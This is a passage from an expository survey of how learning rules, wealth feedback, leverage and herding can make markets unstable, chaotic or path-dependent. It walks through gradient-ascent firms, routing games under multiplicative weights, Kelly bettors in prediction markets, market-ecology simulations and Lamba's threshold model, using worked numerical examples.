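| Equal optimism and pessimism (g = 0, with b positive for one rule and negative for the other) | Fundamental value only | The price begins to cycle |

In the last case, losing the stable equilibrium does not lead to chaos, even in the limit of infinite β. In that limit, all traders use whichever biased rule has just earned more, and the price repeats a cycle of two rounds above fundamental value and two below.

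Price charts do not show β, and whether people forecast with rules like these has to be tested in laboratory experiments. Chaos can also arise without traders switching between rules. Beaumount, Guan and Kercheval, in *Complex Dynamics in Equilibrium Asset Pricing Models with Boundedly Rational, Heterogeneous Agents*, study investors who plan over the long term but do not know one another's preferences, wealth or holdings. The investors start with a guess about how prices are set and keep revising it at a fixed learning rate. Depending on the parameters, prices and trading volume either converge to equilibrium or become chaotic.

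### Firms that adjust their output

Learners can overreact in other places besides the step from a forecast to a trade. Each firm that Cheung and colleagues studied changes its output in the direction that would have raised its last profit, without making a forecast.

Their simplest model has n firms that make the same good. Buyers spend a fixed total of 1 on it, so the price is 1 divided by total output, and each unit costs c to make. Every round, each firm changes its output by η times the extra profit it would earn from one more unit, allowing for the fall in price which that unit would cause. This method is gradient ascent, and η, its step size, is the learning rate. If all firms start with the same output x, they remain identical, and

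x(t+1) = x(t) + η·[(n − 1)/(n²·x(t)) − c]

The only equilibrium output is x* = (n − 1)/(n²c). Near it, each step corrects ηc/x* times the error, so the equilibrium is unstable if η is greater than 2x*/c. Cheung and colleagues prove that the system is chaotic in the Li–Yorke sense when η is at least 3(n − 1)/(n²c²), which equals 3x*/c. They find an output that returns to itself after exactly three rounds, and Li and Yorke showed that any continuous rule in one variable with such a cycle is chaotic.

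Suppose there are two firms, c is 1 and η is 0.9. In equilibrium each firm makes 0.25 units. If both start at 0.26, each firm's output over the next seven rounds is 0.23, 0.32, 0.12, 1.11, 0.41, 0.06 and 3.09. When output is very low, the price is so high that each firm expands enormously, without allowing for the other firm doing the same. The glut takes several rounds to clear, because a firm can cut its output by at most ηc, or 0.9 units, per round.

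Cheung and colleagues stress that chaos can appear at a tiny step size in a market with many firms, because the threshold shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n. But each firm's equilibrium output shrinks in the same proportion, so the step remains large relative to output. At the threshold, a firm facing a very low price cuts its output by almost three times the equilibrium amount in one round, however many firms there are. If η is greater than 4x*/c, the formula can give negative output, so the economically meaningful range for this chaos is fairly narrow.

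The proof also assumes that firms are identical and start alike, but in one simulation, 10,000 firms with different costs started from random outputs and total output still kept fluctuating. Other learning rules can be unstable too. If each of two firms always picks the most profitable reply to the other's last output, they converge to equilibrium when their costs are similar, but move away from it into a cycle when one firm's costs are more than about 5.83 times the other's.

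### A learning rule that converges

Cheung and colleagues proved that learning converges in a related market where firms treat prices as given. This is a Fisher market, in which there is one unit of each good and the buyers, here firms, have fixed budgets. Each firm also values any money it does not spend. A firm that accounts for 30% of the spending on a good receives 30% of the good.

Under the learning rule, called proportional response, each firm calculates what its portion of each good was worth to it and spends that amount on that good in the next round. If the total exceeds its budget, it scales all the amounts down in proportion.

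The proof of convergence relies on each update being a step towards the minimum of a single convex (bowl-shaped) function of everyone's spending, and that minimum is a market equilibrium. After t rounds, the function exceeds its minimum by at most a constant divided by t. The rule has no step size to set, so firms cannot choose one that is too large.

The two rules have different equilibria, so the contrast with gradient ascent is less direct than it seems. Suppose one good is worth 1 to each of two firms, whose budgets are at least 1. If they begin by spending 0.30 and 0.10, they receive 75% and 25% of the good, so they spend 0.75 and 0.25 in the next round and in every round after that. Each firm pays exactly what its share is worth and makes no profit. In the corresponding competition model, each firm spends only 0.25 in equilibrium and makes a profit of 0.25.

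With two firms, proportional response is stable but leaves both worse off than the equilibrium that gradient ascent fails to reach. This gap closes when every firm's budget is small compared with the price of each good. Cheung and colleagues show that in such a market, under mild conditions, the Fisher equilibrium is close to one from which no firm could gain much by changing its spending alone. The result supports price-taking in markets of many small participants, but not for a trader large enough to move the price.

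The example also has a form of path dependence that would not be visible in prices. The good costs 1 in total however much the firms spend at first, but their opening bids determine the 75–25 split, which lasts indefinitely.

### Equilibrium on average

Learners can behave chaotically and still be right on average. In *The Route to Chaos in Routing Games*, Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019) study a crowd of N people who choose each day between two roads. The same mathematics applies to two investment strategies if each becomes less rewarding as more people use it. When a fraction x of the crowd takes road 1, the travel time is (1 − s)·N·x on road 1 and s·N·(1 − x) on road 2. The two times are equal when x = s, which is the only equilibrium with people on both roads.

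People learn by multiplicative weights. After each day, they multiply the probability of choosing each road by (1 − ε) raised to the power of its cost, and then rescale the two probabilities so that they add up to 1. ε is the learning rate. This is the same softmax formula as in the Brock–Hommes model, except that choices depend on costs accumulated over all past rounds instead of the latest profit. The rule becomes simple when written in terms of the log-odds of taking road 1:

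ln[x/(1 − x)] in the next round = ln[x/(1 − x)] now − a·(x − s)

Here a = N·ln[1/(1 − ε)] is the overall strength of the reaction. Near equilibrium, the crowd corrects a·s·(1 − s) times the error, so the equilibrium becomes unstable when a exceeds 2/[s(1 − s)].

If the roads are identical, s is 0.5 and the threshold is 8. At a = 10, almost every starting point leads to a cycle in which 14.5% of the crowd takes road 1 on one day and 85.5% on the next. If the roads differ, the system becomes chaotic in the Li–Yorke sense once a is large enough.

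Yet for any a, and any start with people on both roads, the long-run average of x is exactly s. Summing the log-odds formula over T rounds shows that the log-odds change by −a times the sum of the errors x − s. Because x always stays some distance away from 0 and 1, its log-odds are bounded, and so is the sum of the errors. The average error is this sum divided by T, so it shrinks to zero as T grows. The crowd can still overshoot every day, because overshoots in opposite directions cancel in the average.

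The average cost is another matter, because most people are on the crowded road each time. In the cycle at a = 10, 85.5% of the crowd shares one road with 85.5% of the traffic, and only 14.5% enjoys the nearly empty one. The average cost per person is about 50% higher than at equilibrium. At a = 20, nearly everyone switches road every day and the average cost is 97% higher, close to the worst possible outcome of 100%. In general,

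average cost / equilibrium cost = 1 + variance of x / [s(1 − s)]

A person who picked either road and stayed on it would face only the equilibrium travel time on average, since each road is busy on some days and quiet on others. The learners do worse because they tend to choose the same road on the same days, which congests it. In a market, a similar crowd of traders could buy and sell equal amounts over a year and still lose money because they nearly always trade on the same side as one another.

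This exact match between the average and the equilibrium is a property of the log-odds rule with linear costs, not of chaos in general. In Uchiyama's two-consumer economy, the average price was more than four times the equilibrium price. When Chotibut and colleagues replace the linear costs with polynomial ones, they find only the weaker result that neither road looks significantly cheaper on average.

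### Learning rates that change

Since instability comes from reacting too strongly, an obvious remedy is to let agents adjust their own learning rates. *Chaos Persists in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Learning Despite Adaptive Learning Rates* (Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, Metaxas and colleagues, 2023) analyses one such method in the two-road game. Agents compare the roads' performance over the whole history. They learn slowly when one road has been clearly better, to avoid overshooting, and faster when the two look equally good, in the hope of finding a difference.

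The method fails because a crowd that keeps swinging between the roads makes them equally slow on average, so the historical difference goes to zero. The agents treat this as a reason to explore, and their learning rate converges to the value set for that case, which is the highest available. Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues prove that the system remains Li–Yorke chaotic if the roads differ and the lowest permitted learning rate is high enough, though the average of x still converges to s.

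Their proof does not settle what happens when agents can slow their learning almost to a stop. In a crowd of fixed size, steadily shrinking learning rates eventually remove the instability, but this can take a long time. For example, if the roads are identical, N is 10,000 and the learning rate in round t is 1/√t, the reaction strength a is about 10,000/√t and falls below 8 only after about 1.6 million rounds. Chotibut and colleagues add that if the crowd grows in proportion to √t, the system can remain chaotic forever.

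N matters here because travel on a fully crowded road slows as the number of people on it rises. A market has the same property if traders who act alike each place orders of a fixed size, because their combined price impact then grows with their number. A learning rate that is safe for 100 such traders may be unsafe for 10,000. Agents that learn very slowly would also be slow to respond when conditions really changed, a drawback these games leave out.

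### Which long-run averages depend on the start

In *Natural Invariant Measures for Chaotic Game Dynamics*, Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2026) ask what can be predicted about the two-road game when individual paths cannot be. Their main tool is a natural invariant measure, a probability distribution that gives the share of time a path spends in each range of x and must be the same for typical starting points throughout some region. From it, they can calculate the long-run average of any continuous function of x, including cost and regret, which is the extra cost of learning compared with the best fixed choice.

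Long-run averages of linear quantities, such as x or the cost of one road, equal their equilibrium values from any start with people on both roads. Cost per person is a curved function of x, so its average is generally higher than at equilibrium, by an amount that depends on the pattern the path follows. If there is only one attractor, almost all starting points lead to the same average. An observer who knows the rule can then forecast the long-run average cost, but not the cost on any given day.

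At a ≈ 31.05 and s ≈ 0.375, Bielawski and colleagues find strong numerical evidence of a single distribution spread over a range of values, with no stable cycle. But if s is a fraction such as 2/5 and a is large enough, almost every path settles into a cycle of five rounds, even though the system is still chaotic in the Li–Yorke sense. A much higher learning rate can therefore make typical behaviour regular again.

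Other settings have two attractors, and the average cost then depends on the starting point. At a = 26 and s = 0.3868, the share of people on road 1 can settle into either of two stable cycles. One runs through 4.5%, 99.7%, almost zero and 50.5%, and the other through 95.6%, almost zero, 15.9%, 98.6%, almost zero and 21.9%. The share averages 38.7% in both, as it must, but the average cost is about 69% above the equilibrium level in the four-round cycle and about 75% above it in the six-round cycle.

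A brief disturbance could move the crowd from one cycle to the other, and the resulting higher or lower cost would outlast the disturbance. This is hysteresis in a system with only one equilibrium that has people on both roads. A single equilibrium that attracts every path leaves no permanent memory, but this one repels paths, so that rule does not apply. Anyone who tracked only the average share on each road would miss the lasting change.

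The two attractors can also be of different kinds. Bielawski and colleagues find a stable cycle alongside a chaotic attractor, and argue from their simulations that two chaotic attractors can coexist when a is between 27 and 27.01. In an example from Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues, agents that start at x = 0.2 with a fixed learning rate end up in a periodic cycle, while agents that start there with an adaptive rate converging to the same value end up on the chaotic attractor. Early learning rates can therefore permanently change the outcome even if they don't affect the final rate.

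These results have limits as forecasting tools. For quadratic rules, mathematicians have proved that almost every parameter value gives either a stable cycle or a distribution spread over a range. Bielawski and colleagues have reasons to expect the same for the two-road rule, but they have not proved it. They also leave open what happens in games with more strategies or under other learning rules.

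### From small games to noisy markets

These games have one or two variables, no outside randomness, and agents who all update at the same moment with the same information. Traders on a stock exchange act at different times, see different news and can run out of money. These differences could break up the synchronized overshooting that the chaos depends on.

Chotibut and colleagues answer part of this objection by extending their results to any number of roads, to users who differ from one another and to finite crowds of individual agents. The low dimension therefore simplifies the proofs but does not cause the instability. Randomness is harder to dismiss. In a game with two stable cycles, for instance, occasional large shocks would move the crowd back and forth between them. The starting point would then stop mattering over a very long period, although its influence could last until the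 first shock large enough to push the crowd into the other cycle.

One model that Bayraktar and colleagues survey is close to a noisy version of the Brock–Hommes market. Its traders follow the forecasts of financial "gurus" and are more likely to choose a guru whose advice has been profitable. If trend following is weak enough, the price has a single long-run pattern of fluctuation, so long-run averages do not depend on the starting point.

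Berg, Marsili and colleagues, in *Statistical mechanics of asset markets with private information*, study learning rates in a market with many traders and random news. Each round, the asset's payoff depends on which of many possible states of the world is drawn at random. Traders see only their own private signals, each of which has two possible values and gives a different partial clue to the state. They decide how much money to invest before they know the price, which is the total invested divided by the number of units of the asset. They then invest more after a signal that has been profitable and less after one that has not, and the learning rate sets how fast they adjust.

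When the learning rate is close to zero, prices converge to equilibrium. With a higher rate, the average price in each state of the world hardly changes, but the price fluctuates around that average. When Berg and colleagues raised the learning rate about a hundredfold, the variance around the average grew roughly in proportion. This held for both "naive" traders, who ignored their own price impact, and "sophisticated" ones, who allowed for it.

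Learning destabilizes the two-road game only when the reaction strength passes a threshold, at which point the equilibrium fails abruptly. In the private-information market, any learning rate above zero adds some volatility, because traders adjust to the luck of recent draws as well as to real differences in profit. No threshold appeared in the range tested, and chaos isn't needed to explain the volatility. A price chart from this market could still look much like one from a chaotic market, and both could have the correct average.

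The starting point also affects the two kinds of trader differently. If there are enough traders relative to the number of possible states, naive traders collectively push the price to exactly what the asset will pay in every state. Many combinations of investments produce those prices, and which one the traders reach depends on where they started. Sophisticated traders have only one equilibrium, in investments as well as prices, and they reach it from any starting point if they learn slowly.

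The private-information market adds noise, many traders and differences between them, but its traders still follow a simple fixed rule. Simulations could test whether similar effects appear when deep reinforcement learning trains the traders. The private-information market also gives every trader unlimited wealth, and in the Brock–Hommes model a rule loses influence only because traders stop choosing it. In a real market, a rule can also lose influence because the traders who keep using it lose money and have less to trade with.

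## How gains and losses change whose beliefs set the price

Traders who make money can place larger trades, so past outcomes continue to affect prices through the distribution of wealth, even if no trader remembers those outcomes. The order in which the outcomes occurred may also matter, depending on how traders respond to prices.

### A betting market where nobody changes their mind

In each round, two traders bet on whether an event will happen. They can buy a contract that pays $1 if it happens or one that pays $1 if it doesn't. The optimist puts the probability of the event at 0.6, the pessimist puts it at 0.4, and each starts with half the money in the market. Both follow the Kelly rule, which maximizes the expected growth rate of wealth. Here that means splitting all their money between the two contracts in proportion to their beliefs, so the optimist puts 60% of it on the event happening.

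Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, show that the price of a bet on the event is then the average belief, weighted by wealth. Only one price balances the bets, a point that *Condorcet Markets* (2023) makes for a market where the price is the simple average of beliefs. At the start it is

0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.50

A success (the event happens) multiplies each trader's wealth by belief/price. A failure multiplies it by (1 − belief)/(1 − price).

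After one success, the optimist's share of the money rises to 0.5 × 0.6/0.5, or 60%, and the pessimist's falls to 40%. The price becomes 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. If a failure follows, the optimist's share becomes 0.6 × 0.4/0.48, or 50%, and the price returns to 0.50. If the failure comes first, the optimist's share falls to 40% and the price to 0.48. A success then returns the share to 50% and the price to 0.50.

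Each success multiplies the ratio of the optimist's wealth to the pessimist's by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each failure divides it by 1.5. The ratio therefore depends only on the number of successes and failures, not their order. The market resembles geometric Brownian motion in this respect.

Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that traders' wealth shares in such a market change exactly as Bayes' law would update the probability that each trader is right. They also simulated 100 traders with fixed beliefs spread at random between 0 and 1. Over 150 rounds, the price stayed very close to the fraction of rounds in which the event had happened, even though no trader's belief changed. When the event had happened in 10 of 15 rounds, the richest traders were those with beliefs near two thirds.

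### When a belief follows the price

The order starts to matter if the pessimist learns from prices. In the next example, the pessimist's belief moves by 0.1 in the direction of each price change that the shift in wealth causes. Everything else stays the same.

A success again raises the optimist's share of wealth to 60% and the price to 0.52. In response, the pessimist raises his belief from 0.4 to 0.5, which takes the price to 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.56. A failure then multiplies the optimist's wealth by 0.4/0.44 and the pessimist's by 0.5/0.44, leaving the optimist with 54.5% of the total. The price falls to 0.555, so the pessimist returns to a belief of 0.4 and the price ends at 0.509. The table compares this result with that of a failure followed by a success.

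| Outcome | Optimist's share | Price after wealth shifts | Pessimist's new belief | Final price for the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 60.0% | 0.520 | 0.5 | 0.560 |
| then failure | 54.5% | 0.555 | 0.4 | 0.509 |
| Failure | 40.0% | 0.480 | 0.3 | 0.420 |
| then success | 57.1% | 0.471 | 0.4 | 0.514 |

Both histories contain one success and one failure and end with beliefs of 0.6 and 0.4, so the prices differ only because wealth differs. In each history, the pessimist followed the price in the wrong direction just before the second bet, but the mistake cost more when the failure came first. If the pessimist then stopped adjusting, the ratio of the optimist's wealth to the pessimist's would stay 11% higher in the failure-first history for as long as the two markets had the same outcomes.

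Wealth feedback alone therefore does not necessarily make order matter. In this example, order matters because wealth affects the price, the price affects a belief, and the belief determines the next transfer of wealth.

To reduce their risk, many bettors stake only a fixed fraction of what the Kelly rule recommends, and this has a similar effect. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that staking a fraction is equivalent to staking the full amount on a belief partway between the bettor's own and the market price. When their 100 simulated traders staked one fifth of the Kelly amount, recent outcomes affected the price more than old ones. Reducing each outcome's weight by 4% a round, which halves it after about 17 rounds, fit the price well, though they chose the 4% by hand.

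### Who trades first

Everyone in these markets trades at the same time and price, so nobody goes first. The order can matter when an automated market maker deals with traders one at a time.

For example, suppose the price of a contract starts at 50 cents, rises by 1 cent for each contract bought and falls by 1 cent for each one sold. The optimist wants to hold one contract for every cent the price is below 60. The pessimist wants to have sold one for every cent it is above 40. If the optimist trades first, they buy 5 contracts and the price rises to 55 cents. The pessimist then sells 7.5, which lowers it to 47.5. If the pessimist trades first, the price after each has traded once is 52.5 cents.

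If the two keep taking turns, the price converges to 50 cents whoever goes first, and the optimist ends up with 10 contracts that the pessimist has sold. The optimist pays $5.10 for them when going first and $4.90 when going second, so the order of trading affects the traders' wealth but not the price they converge to. The difference in wealth can then affect the price in a later round if richer traders place larger orders.

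### Do better forecasters end up with the wealth?

The market selection hypothesis, which economists have argued for since the 1950s, holds that markets price assets correctly because poorly informed traders lose their money to better informed ones. It holds in the betting market with fixed beliefs. If the event's true probability is 0.6, the optimist is right, and 100 rounds will typically produce about 60 successes and 40 failures. The ratio of the optimist's wealth to the pessimist's then grows by a factor of 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300, and the price approaches 0.6. Selection can therefore erase the effects of early luck, since an early 11% difference in that ratio no longer noticeably affects the price.

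Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025), in *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, give the general rule for fixed beliefs. For an event with true probability q, the error of a trader with belief b is the relative entropy

q·ln(q/b) + (1 − q)·ln[(1 − q)/(1 − b)]

which is zero only if b equals q. In the long run, the logarithm of the wealth ratio between two traders grows each round by the difference between their errors. If q is 0.55, the optimist's error is about 0.005 and the pessimist's about 0.046, so the optimist still ends up with everything. But the price then converges to 0.6 and not to 0.55. Selection favours the best forecaster present, who may still be wrong.

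Easley and colleagues extend the analysis to traders who learn. They measure success by regret, which here is the difference in log wealth between the best fixed split of money, chosen with hindsight, and the trader's own choices. A trader survives only if their regret never exceeds any competitor's by more than some constant. This condition is demanding because even a tiny regret per round can add up.

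Suppose a market has two Bayesian learners. One starts with a short list of possible probabilities that includes the true one, while the other starts by treating every probability as possible. The first trader's regret stays bounded on average, while the second's is about ½ ln T after T rounds. The second trader also learns the truth, but their wealth relative to the first trader's shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√T. After 10,000 rounds, this ratio is around a hundredth of its original value.

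A short list of possible probabilities gives a trader an advantage only if it includes the true one. If it doesn't, the trader eventually loses everything to a learner who makes fewer assumptions. A Bayesian who makes small random errors in weighing new evidence against old also eventually loses everything to such a learner, even if the errors average zero. The traders who gain wealth therefore don't always use the method that would be most reliable in other conditions.

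Shifting wealth toward traders who have been right can also leave a market badly prepared for change. If the event's probability is 0.6 for 1,000 rounds and then drops to 0.4, the optimist will be about 1.5²⁰⁰ times as rich as the pessimist by then. The pessimist is now right, but needs about another 1,000 rounds to catch up. In a real market, the pessimist would have become too poor to buy a single contract long before the change. A Bayesian learner who has become nearly certain of the old probability has the same problem. Easley and colleagues propose a modified version of Bayes' law that never lets the weight on any candidate probability become too small, so the learner can recover quickly.

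The selection result requires a complete market, meaning one where traders can bet on every possible outcome. Traders must also take prices as given and save at the same rate, since a good forecaster who spends heavily can fall behind a worse one who reinvests everything. *Market selection with learning and catching up with the Joneses* (2011) largely confirms the selection hypothesis for complete markets where investors learn and have diverse beliefs. The outcome is less clear when traders' bets depend on the price.

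### When success depends on who else has money

*Evolution and market behavior with endogenous investment rules* (Bottazzi and Dindo, 2010) studies a complete betting market where traders respond to current or past prices. A trader's forecast error therefore changes with the price, which depends on how much money each trader has. A trader may forecast better when a rival is rich than when the rival is poor.

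Suppose the true probability is 0.55, and the optimist and the pessimist are cautious Kelly bettors who each stake one fifth of the Kelly amount. When the optimist has nearly all the money, the price is near 0.6 and the pessimist bets as if their belief were 0.56. This is closer to the truth than 0.6, so the pessimist gains. When the pessimist has nearly all the money, the price is near 0.4 and the optimist gains by betting as if their belief were 0.44. Neither is driven out, and the price keeps fluctuating. If both had bet the full Kelly amount, the optimist would have taken everything. *Automated and Distributed Statistical Analysis of Economic Agent-Based Models* (2021) uses simulation to estimate the long-run average price and wealth shares in a market of such cautious bettors.

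Traders who overreact against one another's prices can produce the opposite result. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.5. When the last price was above 0.5, the optimist bets as if the probability were 0.6 and the pessimist as if it were 0.2. When the last price was 0.5 or less, the optimist bets as if it were 0.8 and the pessimist as if it were 0.4. If the optimist has most of the money, the price is near 0.6, where the optimist is wrong by 0.1 and the pessimist by 0.3, so the optimist tends to get richer. If the pessimist has most of the money, the price is near 0.4 and the pessimist tends to get richer. The price therefore ends near 0.6 or near 0.4, depending on early luck or the initial division of wealth.

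Such markets may have no consistent ranking of strategies. Bottazzi and Dindo construct three rules, here called A, B and C. A drives out B, and B drives out C, yet A cannot drive out C. Bottazzi and Dindo say that when A and C compete, either C takes everything or the price fluctuates indefinitely. But a long enough run of failures would give C nearly all the wealth from any starting point, so the fluctuation should also eventually end with C taking everything.

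In their model, a disturbance can also permanently change wealth without permanently changing the price. Suppose one trader always bets as if the probability were 0.5. Another does the same when the last price was 0.5, but lowers its estimate by 0.02 for every 0.01 the last price was above 0.5, and raises it by the same amount for every 0.01 below. After a small disturbance, the price returns to 0.5 if this second trader is not too rich. The traders then bet identically again, so neither gains on the other and nothing restores the earlier division of wealth.

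The division of wealth affects how the market responds to the next disturbance, because the feedback gain is −2 times the reactive trader's share of wealth. At a 40% share, the gain is −0.8 and disturbances die out, but at 60% it is −1.2 and the price overshoots by more each time. If the true probability is 0.5, the reactive trader loses money on average whenever the price is disturbed, so selection tends to shrink that trader's share and stabilize the market. A few lucky bets can still make the market unstable for a while, and this would not be visible in the price until the next disturbance.

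In every market of this kind, a trader who knows the true probabilities and bets according to them never vanishes, and Bottazzi and Dindo find that prices then end up correct. This trader may still not end up with all the money, because another trader who learns from past prices can survive by copying the correct ones.

Shares, unlike bets, don't expire after one round, so a price change directly alters the wealth of everyone who holds them. Anufriev and Bottazzi, in *Market Equilibria under Procedural Rationality*, include these capital gains and losses in a market with a share and a riskless bond. In equilibrium, either the share and the bond earn the same expected return and every trader's wealth grows at the same rate, or one or a few traders end up with everything. An equilibrium is stable only if no other strategy would increase wealth faster than the survivors' strategies do and the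 survivors don't react too strongly to past returns. An earlier version, *Price and Wealth Dynamics in a Speculative Market* (Anufriev and Bottazzi, 2006), concludes that survival depends on the whole mix of strategies present, so the selection argument fails in general.

### Market ecology

Comparing strategies to species is natural if a strategy's profits depend on who else has money. Farmer developed this comparison in *Market force, ecology, and evolution*, where the money invested in a strategy corresponds to a species' population. Scholl, Calinescu and Farmer (2020) applied it to a simulated market with three strategies in *How Market Ecology Explains Market Malfunction*.

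Value investors estimate what a share is worth from its dividends and hold more of it when it is cheap. They compete with trend followers and noise traders. Noise traders buy and sell largely at random, with a slight preference for cheap shares. All three groups divide their money between the share and a bond that pays 1% a year. Each simulated day, the model searches for the price at which their total demand equals the number of shares available. Farmer's original version used a price impact function instead, which Scholl and colleagues say hides much of the effect of wealth on returns.

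Scholl and colleagues first held each strategy's wealth constant and measured its average return at every possible division of wealth among the strategies. A strategy generally earned less the larger it was, because it used up the opportunities it depended on. This crowding hurt trend followers most. The researchers then let the strategies reinvest their returns, so that each strategy's wealth grew or shrank with its own performance.

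On average, most divisions of wealth moved towards a single point where all three strategies earned about 2.05% a year, compared with about 2% for buying and holding the share. At that point, noise traders had 43% of the wealth, value investors 34% and trend followers 23%. Crowding acts as negative feedback there, because if one strategy grows too large, its own return falls and the returns of the other two rise.

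Individual runs looked very different from this average. Scholl and colleagues ran each simulation for 200 years from a random division of wealth. The final divisions were often more than 20% away from the equal-return point, and large shifts in wealth took more than a century. The pull towards the point is weak compared with the random variation in each strategy's returns. Making noise traders more erratic noticeably slowed the approach, but varying the reinvestment rate from 0.1 to 3 times its normal value had little effect on its speed.

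Luck dominates because a real advantage can take so long to confirm. If one strategy's annual Sharpe ratio (its average return divided by the standard deviation of its returns) is higher than another's by d, it takes roughly (2/d)² years of data to confirm the advantage at two standard deviations. The US stock market has a Sharpe ratio of about 0.5, so a strategy with a ratio 20% higher has an advantage of 0.1, which takes (2/0.1)², or 400 years, to confirm. An advantage of 0.5 would take only 16 years, which fits Farmer's earlier estimate that markets need years to decades to become efficient. Small mistakes therefore last much longer than large ones, which can disappear fairly quickly.

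Some starting splits of wealth do not lead to the equal-return point, even on average. When noise traders begin with almost all the wealth, the market moves towards a state where at least one strategy has no wealth. When trend followers begin with most of it, prices become unstable and wealth follows no simple path. Scholl and colleagues consider this second case unrealistic except perhaps in extreme conditions.

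Their simulations don't show whether the starting point has a permanent effect. They report that the distribution of wealth across all runs stabilized within 200 years, apart from random fluctuations. But this distribution pools runs from every starting point, so it would stabilize even if different starting points led to different permanent outcomes. A direct test would compare the long-run results of runs grouped by starting point.

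In the simulations, the division of wealth among strategies affected how the price behaved. In one 200-year run, the three strategies' wealth explained 79% of the variation in volatility and 33% of the variation in the gap between price and fundamental value. Volatility was highest when value investors had suffered sudden losses while trend followers were still rich, a warning sign that a trader could not see from the current price alone.

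### Losses that force traders to sell

Borrowing makes wealth feedback much faster. In *Leverage Causes Fat Tails and Clustered Volatility* (2009), Thurner, Farmer and Geanakoplos simulated funds that borrow from banks to buy a share when it is cheap. A fund's leverage is the value of its shares divided by its own wealth. If leverage exceeds the bank's limit, the bank makes a margin call, a demand that the fund repay part of its loan. The fund usually sells shares to do so.

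With a leverage limit of 5, a fund that has $20 of its own can borrow $80 and hold $100 of shares. If the price falls by 5%, the shares are worth $95 and the fund's own wealth is $15. The bank now allows it to hold only $75 of shares, so it must sell $20 worth, more than a fifth of what it has, even if it considers the lower price a bargain. If the fund had been below its limit, it would normally have bought more and supported the price.

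The other traders in this model spend an amount of cash that doesn't depend on the price. The feedback gain from funds at their limit is therefore the limit times the fraction of all shares they own. If the limit is 5 and they own 10% of the shares, the gain is 0.5 and an initial fall of 2% becomes a fall of 4%. If they own 20%, the gain is 1 and the fall continues until funds go bankrupt or something else changes. A run of profits can raise the gain to 1 by making the funds larger, even if their strategy and the bank's limit stay the same.

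Without borrowing, price changes in the simulation were close to a normal distribution, and the funds slightly reduced volatility. With a leverage limit of 10, large falls became far more common. Doubling the size of a fall made it only about six times rarer, compared with about eight times in data on US shares. The largest falls all came when at least one fund was at its limit. The outside shocks that set off crashes were typically no larger than usual. The same shock could be harmless at one time and cause a crash at another, depending on the funds' wealth and debt.

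In good times, selection shifts wealth toward funds that use more leverage. Thurner and colleagues gave nine funds a leverage limit of 3 and varied the limit of a tenth. The tenth fund earned higher returns when its limit was above 3, so it attracted more money from investors. In simulations with both cautious and aggressive funds, the aggressive ones gained wealth until a crash wiped most of them out. Average leverage then started to climb again. A strategy can therefore outgrow its competitors over a long period and still be the most likely to fail.

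Even the Kelly rule no longer rules out bankruptcy if the trader has to estimate the odds. Scholl and colleagues tested a Kelly investor who used past prices and dividends to decide how much to borrow. This investor usually survived for a long time, but could go bankrupt when a long rise in prices led the investor to borrow heavily just before a sudden drop.

Banks that lower leverage limits to protect themselves can cause more defaults. Thurner and colleagues compared a fixed limit with one that banks lowered whenever the market had recently been volatile. The variable limit was never higher than the fixed one, yet it led to more defaults when the maximum leverage was between about 7 and 15. Banks lowered it for every fund at the same time, so the funds all had to sell into a falling market.

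The result depends on how funds and banks deal with losses. As Thurner and colleagues point out, the feedback would disappear if funds never sold into a falling market and bankrupt funds handed their shares to the bank, which then kept them. The model replaces each failed fund after 100 rounds with a new one that has the same strategy and the original starting wealth, so a crash can remove buyers only temporarily.

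## Why a market may not return when the cause is removed

A temporary event can keep affecting a market after it ends, through traders' positions and their decisions about whether to trade at all, as well as through their wealth. An investor who sells on a false rumour may not buy back after the denial. A market maker who withdraws during a rush of orders may stay out afterwards because being the only one to return would lose money.

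### Thresholds that a price chart does not show

The slow-moving investors in Lamba's market switch between the asset and cash when the price crosses one of their two private thresholds. An owner might sell to limit a loss or to take a profit. An investor with cash might buy because the asset looks cheap after a fall, or because a rise seems likely to continue. After switching, the investor gets two new thresholds, one 5–25% below the current price and one 5–25% above it.

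Faster traders, whom the model does not simulate individually, turn news into price changes. The slow investors' net purchases also move the price. Lamba's *Implausible Equilibrium Solutions in Economics and Finance* uses a later version of the model and sets this price impact so that the price rises by about 22% if the slow investors go from evenly split to all owning the asset.

Suppose a false rumour and the selling it sets off lower the price from 100 to 96. As the price falls, it crosses the lower thresholds of 3,000 owners, who sell, and 2,000 investors with cash, who buy. Their net sales of 1,000 units account for about 0.4 points of the fall, so when a denial reverses the effect of the rumour, the price returns only to 99.6. None of the 5,000 investors switches back, because each one's new upper threshold is at least 5% above the price at which they last traded, and so above 100.

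If 2,500 owners had sold and 2,500 other investors had bought, the price would have returned to exactly 100, but the state of the market would still have changed.

When investors don't influence one another, this memory fades. At the model's settings, an investor switches about once every two years on average. Owners and non-owners are equally likely to switch, so the larger group loses more members and the split returns towards even.

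### Herding moves the thresholds

Herding can stop this return. Lamba assumes that investors in the minority, meaning whichever of the two groups is smaller, feel growing pressure to join the majority. Measured in logarithms of the price, their thresholds change in each time step as follows:

L(t+1) = L(t) + C·m·Δ + noise

U(t+1) = U(t) − C·m·Δ + noise

L and U are the lower and upper thresholds, m is the majority's share of investors minus the minority's, Δ is the length of the step, and C is the strength of herding. The majority's thresholds change only through the noise, while the interval between a minority investor's thresholds shrinks, so minority investors tend to switch sooner. Their switching increases the majority, which makes the remaining minority's intervals shrink faster.

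Such pressure can be rational. *A queueing theory description of fat-tailed price returns in imperfect financial markets* (2009) points out that professional investors can lose their jobs or their clients' money if they depart from the average and turn out to be wrong.

Lamba estimated C from the same consideration. Clients often review a fund's performance every quarter, so Lamba supposed that a typical investor outnumbered three to one would join the majority after about 80 trading days. A day is 0.00004 units of the model's time, and a three-to-one split makes m 0.5. If C is 100, each threshold moves 0.2% a day towards the price and covers a typical initial distance of 15% in about 80 days.

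The evenly split market becomes unstable at much weaker herding than this. In the 2010 simulations, where C varied between investors, the split stayed close to even only if the largest C was below 10. In the later version, where all investors had the same C, the limit was about 5. At a C of 40, the split became as uneven as the model allowed. Lamba's browser simulation of the model, *Far-From-Equilibrium Dynamics*, gives 300 as the best estimate of C for real markets, which would put them even further into the unstable range.

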